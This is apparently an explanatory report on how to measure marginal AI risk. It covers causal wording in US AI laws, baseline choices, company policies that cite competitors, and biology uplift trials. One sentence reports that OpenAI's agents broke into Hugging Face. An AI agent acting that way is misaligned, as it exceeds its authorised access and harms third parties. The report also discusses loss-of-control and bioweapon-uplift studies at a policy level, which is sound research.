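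In a chatbot case, a family might show that a safeguard against conversations about suicide was defective and argue that suicide is the typical result of such a defect. The company would then have to show that the death would have happened anyway, so uncertainty about the cause, which usually defeats the family's claim, would count against the company. It is unclear whether judges will call suicide "typically consistent" with a failed safeguard.

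### Causal wording in American AI laws

Laws about catastrophic AI risks use looser causal language than the "but for" test. California's governor vetoed the state's first such bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Link between the model and the harm | Size of harm |
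|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage for some kinds of harm |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act as first passed | "caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions if another person did the harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
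| RAISE Act as amended | "materially contribute" | As in SB 53 |

The words "enabled" and "contribute" both cover a model that helped an attacker who might have succeeded without it. The first version of the RAISE Act was stricter when a human attacker intervened between the developer's conduct and the harm. It required that the developer's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm and that the attacker's act be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

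Both California texts have a separate rule for information the attacker could have found elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the large models it covered. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of any size. Under SB 1047, a developer could therefore have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer, but under SB 53 it has to point to something like a website or a book. OpenAI replied about the Las Vegas bombing that the information was already on the internet. These exclusions allow that kind of argument, although the attack was far too small for either law to apply.

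SB 53 also applies its causal test to future harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such a disaster, and the disaster doesn't have to be more likely than not. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

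## What the system should be compared with

Whether a model looks dangerous or harmless can depend on the baseline it is compared with. SB 1047 and SB 53 use different baselines, and only SB 1047 would have let a developer cite a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer.

Suppose that 30% of novices finish the earlier invented laboratory task with a new model. The other figures in the table are also invented.

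| Comparison group | Success rate | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet search only | 20% | +10 points |
| Novices with the best chatbot of 2023 | 22% | +8 points |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 29% | +1 point |
| Novices with a competitor's model | 31% | −1 point |
| Trained biologists without AI | 70% | −40 points |

The developer could truthfully report any of these. It could say, based on the same trial, that its model makes novices 50% more likely to succeed or that its model adds nothing to what people can already get.

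### Five possible baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions all five kinds of baseline and says the right one may depend on the purpose.

A baseline without AI suits crimes such as ransomware, because there are records of them from before chatbots existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline but makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. These can't happen without AI, so there is no baseline harm to subtract.

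A past year, often 2023, gives a fixed baseline. People already had chatbots in 2023, so it isn't quite a world without AI, and the comparison gets harder to test as developers retire their old models. Comparing a system with the previous model is much easier, because the developer has both versions. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one.

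A competitor's model represents what people could use instead of the system. Unaided humans are the natural comparison for judging whether a system can do an expert's job.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, whatever the baseline. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

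*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reduced the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the table, the new model adds 8 to 10 points over a pre-AI baseline and nothing over a post-AI one. The researchers found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which type they used, and recommended that developers do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the baselines as varied and the use of marginal risk as inconsistent.

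### Small steps that add up

The researchers' main worry about post-AI baselines is drift. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely than the one before. Together they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A developer who allows a rise of up to 10% over the previous model would approve all ten. If she measured the 10% from a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first release, she would reject the second model, which brings the total rise to 10.25%.

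Trials would make the drift harder to see. If novices' success rate starts at 20% and each release raises it by 5%, the first release takes it to 21%. Researchers would need about 26,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. After ten releases the rate is about 33%, and detecting the whole rise would take only about 190 people per group. A developer who compared each model with the previous one in a trial of ordinary size could find no significant uplift ten times in a row.

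The 5% is an illustration. Nobody has measured such a series, and a release with better safeguards can be safer than the one before. But the concern is common. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and it especially objects to developers justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with their own last one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical standards from marginal risk assessments and has warned that marginal assessments could lead to "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues.

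A fixed baseline shows the drift, but someone still has to decide how much drift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a developer has stated no limit, the total could rise by 63% without breaking any of the developer's own rules.

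### The case for counting rivals' models

The best reason to use a moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can freely get an equally capable one. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard that removed half the risk of a $10 billion loss broke even when the probability of that loss was 0.2%. If nine in ten of the attackers it stops switch to a rival's unprotected model, the safeguard removes only 5% of the risk, and the break-even probability rises to 2%. If all of them switch, it removes none of the risk and the $10 million is wasted.

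OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified lowering their safeguards when a rival's are weaker by saying that total risk would hardly change. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would first have to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Developers struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even in their own models. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from a model's behaviour.

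The third condition depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. An attacker who had never heard of the weaker model might go straight to the famous one. If only four in ten switched, the safeguard in the example would still remove 30% of the risk, and it would break even at about 0.33%.

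Accidents are different because nobody seeks them out. If one chatbot gives bad health advice to its 10 million users, that doesn't excuse a second company for giving the same advice to 100 million users, because it would expose ten times as many people. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If two models each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a loss of control is almost 2%.

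A rival's model is a fair part of the baseline for some kinds of misuse, but hardly ever for accidents. A company that relaxed all its safeguards because one competitor was reckless would be applying this reasoning far beyond the cases where it holds.

### Two developers who excuse each other

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and attackers will use either. If one company adds safeguards, the attackers move to the other's model. Each company can therefore say that its own model adds no risk, although the two models together account for all the added risk. The two referees who both reject a paper present the same problem, except that the companies know about each other and decide again with every release whether to add safeguards.

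Expectations can have the same effect before any company releases a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's risk would still be 1% a month even if other laboratories were just as careless.

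The post also suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply to *marginal risk is bs* gave the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The first two together have a 96% chance of causing at least one disaster, and the third raises it to 99.2%, so the third developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each had a 1% chance instead, the third would add just under one point to a total of about 3%, which fits the post's estimate. The reply's arithmetic is right, but its example also shows that a small marginal risk is a poor excuse, because the excuse works best when the other developers are already reckless.

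Other industries rarely let a company justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a competitor's worse record. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe overall, so the baseline can only move towards greater safety.

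Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. No single mine could have saved him by taking precautions, yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable. A company that dropped a safeguard because of a competitor would also find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

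### What company policies say about competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table quotes a baseline from each of the six, with Anthropic's taken from its newer text.

| Company and date of policy | Baseline in its own words | Use |
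|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | Judging whether a model can replace scarce experts in making new chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "baseline risk from other deployments" | Judging whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Adjusting how securely it protects a model |
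| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | Setting its highest threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" | Assessing dangerous capabilities |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Setting thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks |

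Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. In the two-company example, neither model would meet it, because the attack would happen without either one.

Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives 2023 as an example of the baseline for what a model can do, but allows the company to take competitors into account when it decides whether to go ahead. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company can't control the others, but if every developer treats the others' risks as unavoidable, each can again use them to excuse its own.

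The policy does make the argument harder to use without scrutiny. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the company's board and its separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

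Anthropic's firmest promises to delay also depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them. In other cases, including the one people worry about most, where Anthropic has no lead and its competitors are careless, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

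GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this approach, argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses competitors more directly. It lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out.

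The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's, but allows it to lower them to just above that level. If one company's safeguards drop from 10 to 4 on an imaginary scale, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 10 to 5, and so could any other company with the same clause. The least careful developer would then determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

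The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still used the framework to classify a new model.

Google DeepMind has partly moved away from this approach. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept the option to use weaker security for a model no more capable than others already available.

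### Judging AI against the realistic alternative

In *Death by AI* (2026), the psychologist Paul Bloom worries that people will reject AI systems that save lives because they don't compare them with the alternatives. Most safety researchers are more worried that a comparison will make AI look too safe. Bloom begins with Kit Kat, a popular San Francisco cat that a Waymo taxi ran over in October 2025. He says people ask whether Waymo cars ever kill, or whether chatbots ever give bad medical advice, and want to get rid of them because the answer is yes. He thinks they should ask whether the systems do better or worse than what they would replace.

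He blames two errors. People give too much weight to vivid cases, and they are biased towards the way things are, so they compare a new technology with perfection. To expose the bias, he imagines that all taxis had always been driverless and that switching to human drivers would kill five more people in a city each year. Few people would support the switch without a large benefit to offset the deaths, so he thinks those who work to keep driverless taxis off the road bear some responsibility for the deaths that result.

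Bloom is surely right that a list of failures isn't enough to decide whether to use a system. He complains that the New York Times tested chatbots on tax returns and found that they did poorly, without testing a tax-preparation company, and that studies of chatbots' medical mistakes often leave out doctors' mistakes. His argument is hardest to apply when nobody knows how good the alternative is. He assumes the five deaths in his example, and people also dispute which drivers real taxis should be compared with.

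*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess the marginal risk of replacing an existing process with an AI system when nobody knows the right answers against which to check either one. Outcomes may come years later or never, and people often treat a long-standing process as safe by convention without having measured it.

Suppose an AI system and a hospital's doctors read the same 1,000 scans and agree on 950 of them. On those 950 they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. The hospital therefore knows that switching to the AI system would have raised the error rate on these scans by at most 5 points, and it has to follow up only the 50 patients whose readings differed to find out which reader is more accurate. If the two disagreed on 400 scans, their error rates could differ by as much as 40 points, and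 the hospital would learn very little from the comparison.

The alternative can also differ between users. Suppose people who confide in a chatbot come to serious harm at a rate of 3 per 1,000, whatever they would have done without it. Half would otherwise have seen a therapist, and their rate would have been 1 per 1,000. The other half would have talked to nobody, and their rate would have been 5 per 1,000. The average without the chatbot is also 3, so the chatbot makes no difference overall, although it harms the first group and protects the second. If the chatbot became so convenient that 80% of its users would otherwise have seen a therapist, the average without it would fall to 1.8. The chatbot would then add 1.2 harms per 1,000 users, even though the rate among its users was still 3.

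Comparing the chatbot with a single "realistic alternative" leaves out differences in what people would use without it. It would be more useful to ask who uses the chatbot instead of a therapist, and whether the company could direct those people back to one.

Sometimes the realistic alternative is a better version of the same system. Bloom himself wants companies to fix specific flaws, and mentions a suggestion that Waymo put cameras under its cars. A driverless taxi could be safer than human drivers and still kill a cat or a child that a cheap camera would have saved. Comparing the taxi with human drivers helps a city decide whether to allow it, but doesn't excuse the company for leaving out the camera.

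### Letting the decision name the baseline

Different baselines answer different questions, so no experiment can show that one of them is correct. A developer deciding whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks needs to know what attackers would use instead, including competitors' models. An engineer checking an update for new faults needs to compare it with the previous version. A hospital choosing who reads its scans needs the error rate of the doctors it would actually employ, and a court needs to compare the product with a version that lacks the alleged fault.

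A government deciding whether AI has made attacks too likely needs a baseline without AI, or at least one from a fixed year. If it used today's models as the baseline, the baseline would already include the models it was worried about.

Readers of most published claims face different decisions, so the claims should include more than one comparison. For the invented trial, a developer could report that 30% of novices finished with its model, compared with 20% using internet search and 31% using the best model they could already get. A reader deciding about this release could compare the 30% with the 31%, and someone worried about the trend could compare it with the 20%.

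The right comparison also depends on how many developers the decision covers. A company acting alone may reasonably treat its competitors' models as fixed, but a government writing a rule for all developers can't, because the rule would change those models too. It has to compare what happens if every developer follows the rule with what happens if none does. In the two-company example, safeguards at either company alone would prevent nothing, but a rule that covered both could stop the attackers.

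## What trials of AI help in biology show about misuse risk

Researchers cannot ethically run a trial in which people try to make a biological weapon, so they measure a proxy, something they can safely score in place of the harm. Proxies have included written plans, test questions and laboratory work with harmless materials. A trial can show whether AI helped people with the proxy, but this does not by itself show whether that help would lead to more attacks. Trial results so far vary a great deal depending on the proxy.

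### Plans on paper

In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4, a model now several generations old, helped people with research tasks related to creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant.

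Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, compared the number of successes instead of average scores. On one task, he found that 4 of the 25 experts with the model succeeded, versus 1 of the 25 without it, a risk ratio of 4.

That ratio depends on only five people, so it could be due to chance. If the model made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded in either group, a random split of the 50 experts would still put at least four of the five in the model's group about 17% of the time (a one-sided exact test, *p* ≈ 0.17). Six successes against one would have just passed the usual 5% level. Marcus's count also covers only one of several tasks, and comparing more tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance.

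These results don't rule out that GPT-4 helped. OpenAI would have needed about 100 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 16%. With only 25 in each group, it would usually have missed a fourfold increase like this.

In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The report lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

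Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that people with the model scored 2.5 times as high as people without it. That was below the ratio of 5 that Anthropic had treated as a sign of significant added risk, but the company applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

The table gives the ratios that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* collected from trials of this kind. RAND's trial compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

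| Trial | Participants | Ratio of scores | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 people | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (first trial) | Not published | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later trial) | 8 to 10 per group | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 2.5 | Yes |

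Sonnet 3.7 appears twice, with a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 and a nonsignificant ratio of 1.5. With groups of ten, chance can easily produce a difference that large, so the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 for the two newer models may also be due to chance.

A ratio of scores is also harder to interpret than a ratio of successes. Suppose people average 20 points without AI and 50 with it, a ratio of 2.5. If the graders add 20 points for easy steps that everyone gets right, the averages become 40 and 70 and the ratio falls to 1.75, even though nobody's performance has changed. If people without AI average 25 points out of 100, no model could reach a ratio of 5, because a perfect score is only four times as high.

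### Test questions

The largest gain comes from a study done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several AI models. Another 47 people, who could program and had scientific or technical training, worked on coding problems under one of those two conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

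Chance probably doesn't explain a ratio that far above 1. But the blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that the novices got about 5% right without AI and 17% with it, so even with AI they got roughly five in six wrong. These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, and the published ratio presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The written answers also came from the same ten people, which is a small sample of novices no matter how many questions they answered.

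The questions were very hard, though, and experts did badly too. On one of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22% without AI and novices with AI averaged 28%, while the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with them. Some novices would have scored higher by copying the models' answers.

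### Work in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A researcher on the next trial recalls, in a piece for the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2026), that nobody knew whether this meant novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of LLM assistance at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Working alone and with harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

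The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 used the internet on devices that blocked AI tools. Only four of those 76 later admitted to using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

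The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, giving a risk ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured AI. 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without it (*p* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model to estimate the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind. The estimated ratio was 1.4, with a 95% chance, on the model's assumptions, that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

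### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

If one more person with AI had finished, the two groups would have had almost the same completion rate. With so few successes, the trial is compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points to AI raising it by about 7. The researchers had designed the trial expecting 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

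If the true effect were at the top of the interval, where AI multiplies novices' success rate by 2.6, about 17% of them would finish with AI instead of 6.6% without it, and few people would call that safe.

The trial does give some evidence about very large effects. Even though only 6.6% of the control group finished, about 60 people per group would have given a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise, and Hong and colleagues had more than that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems fair for these novices, these tasks and mid-2025 models.

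The results that favour AI are weaker than they look. The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than the same lead across 22 separate experiments would be, because the same people took all the steps. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to last. When the researchers allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They also devised the combined estimate of 1.4 after seeing how few people had finished, and its range includes no effect.

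AI most likely helped these novices a little. It's unclear whether a small gain matters, and the trial isn't precise enough to distinguish a 10% improvement from a doubling.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

The models used in the laboratory were already beating experts on virology tests. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined whether AI companies' biology evaluations measure the risk of someone developing a bioweapon. Citing that analysis, Hong and colleagues say current tests don't measure hands-on skill or whether a plan would work in practice.

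The trial's results also suggest that a test written by experts makes a model look more useful to novices than it is. The questions already contain the right technical terms and details, whereas a novice in the lab has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

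Better models may not help novices much if the main obstacle is manual skill, but they could help a lot if it is bad advice. To find out which it was, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the task in which the AI group had lost its lead. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer.

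In the AI group, only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which put the rate at 21% and made the practical work look like the barrier. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be at most about twice the control group's rate. Even this estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice were presumably more able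 than the rest.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But this result shows what novices can do without AI. If they can learn such skills from videos, the danger is greater than people thought, and AI's share of it may be smaller.

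### Trials with 2026 models

Critics of the laboratory trial often say, correctly, that its models are out of date. The newest was Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. By late 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two newer trials done on paper, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *RSP Evaluations*, unofficial notes on the card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

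People made an average of 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the newer model, which suggests that the newer model gives better help. But they averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, so they apparently did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful for this task or, more likely, the averages are noisy. The averages also don't show much about how people would do with the internet alone, because they only compare models with each other.

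Test scores have kept rising since Hong and colleagues found so little effect, but they were already high then, so higher scores alone are weak evidence that the next trial will turn out differently. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer measure a model's progress. The recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risks. Given these gains and the corrected mistakes, it would be unwise to treat the 2025 result as a description of current models, but neither shows what a new trial would find.

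### Novices or trained biologists

People also disagree about whom to test. The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If lack of expertise stops most would-be attackers, a tool that supplies it could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

The case for testing trained biologists is that they know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they can use what it gives them. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other studies have found that AI systems speed up trained researchers' work. Anthropic has also become more concerned about skilled groups. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Mythos Preview had trouble telling workable plans from unworkable ones, according to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the unofficial notes. A user would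 need expertise to make up for that weakness.

Ratios of success rates with and without AI can mislead. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and raises a trained biologist's from 10% to 12%. The ratio is 2 for the novice and 1.2 for the biologist, but the biologist's chance rises by 200 times as many percentage points. AI would then add more successful attacks by novices than by biologists only if more than 200 times as many novices tried. Nobody knows how many people in either group would try.

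A trial with novices therefore can't show how much AI helps experts, and a good result for one group shouldn't reassure anyone about the other. Of the trials described here, only OpenAI's compared experts with and without AI separately from students, and it had 25 experts in each group. A larger trial with trained biologists would probably be more useful now than another small one with students.

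### Volunteers, tasks and attacks

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make a trial overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and paid them by the hour. An attacker would have to get the equipment and materials, perhaps in secret. But the participants had only about 156 hours each, worked alone, and weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker could spend years on a plan and recruit a friend who knows some biology.

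These conditions were the same for both groups, so the comparison between them is fair for these volunteers, but the ratio might be different for other people. With another six months, the people without AI might have caught up, or the AI group's lead in the early steps might have turned into a lead in completed work.

Carrying out an attack is also harder than succeeding at the tasks in these trials. Participants did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them into one project and overcome further obstacles that no trial has tested. The forecasters who linked a fivefold gain in a trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak evidently thought that much of the gain would not carry over to a real attack.

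An improvement at one step of a project matters more if that is where people usually fail. Raising success at growing cells from 55% to 69% makes the whole project at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed, if nothing else changes. A step that only 5% of people get through leaves room for a much larger effect. But because so few participants succeed at such steps, trials provide the least evidence about AI help where it would matter most.

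*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking whether gains on a proxy predict gains on other, similar tasks before anyone relies on the proxy. It suggests a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is low, since a proxy with that correlation would account for only about 6% of the variation in the outcome it stands for. Researchers also can't check whether gains on a harmless task predict gains on a harmful one, because they would have to run the harmful task that the proxy is meant to replace.

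### What would settle the question

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends that every uplift trial have at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether people improve on the model's own answers or make them worse, as some novices in the computer-based study seem to have done. In a laboratory trial, this condition can cover only the parts that someone can do at a computer, but it would still have been useful in 2025. If the researchers had first asked the models alone to choose the materials, they would probably have learned before the trial that the advice was often wrong.

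Under the same proposal, a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying (its example is a ratio of 5). If a result isn't significant, researchers would test whether the effect falls within limits they set in advance, instead of just reporting no difference.

If somebody succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is infinite, and the proposal treats this as a sign of a new and dangerous capability. That suggestion needs care, because in two groups of 77, a single success in the AI group would be enough to make the ratio infinite. If only one person succeeded, that person would be in the AI group half the time even if AI had no effect.

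A ratio of 5 is arguably also too high a limit for a harm this serious, so suppose researchers want to test for a doubling. The table shows roughly how many people they would need in each group for a 95% chance of a clear answer at the usual significance level.

| Aim | If 6.6% succeed without AI | If 20% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a doubling | 530 | 135 |
| Rule out a doubling, if AI has no effect | 770 | 220 |

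*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. At that level, a trial would need about 810 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

With 770 people in each group, a confidence interval entirely below 2 would mean that AI doesn't double success for similar people doing similar work, and one entirely above 2 would justify treating the model as a serious help. An interval from 1.2 to 2.5 would show that AI helps but leave open whether it doubles success. The researchers should use the best current models without safeguards and repeat the trial with trained biologists.

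A trial that large would be expensive. The 2025 trial offered its participants about 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total, and one with 1,540 people on the same schedule would need about 240,000. Researchers would need far fewer people if more of them finished, which easier tasks or more time would allow. They could also count completed steps instead of completed projects. Each of these changes would make the result more precise, but easier tasks and single steps are less like what an attacker would have to do.

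*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running large trials only for models whose predicted uplift is high. Researchers would first have to run enough trials to learn how scores and uplift are related. So far there has been one large trial of laboratory work, and the models it tested had excellent benchmark scores but little measurable effect.

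## What driverless cars show about counting prevented harm

Driverless taxis offer the best data so far on harm that an AI system may have prevented. Companies in the United States have to report the taxis' crashes to the government, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. They still have to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, and the estimate depends a good deal on which human drivers they choose.

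### How Waymo estimates the crashes it avoided

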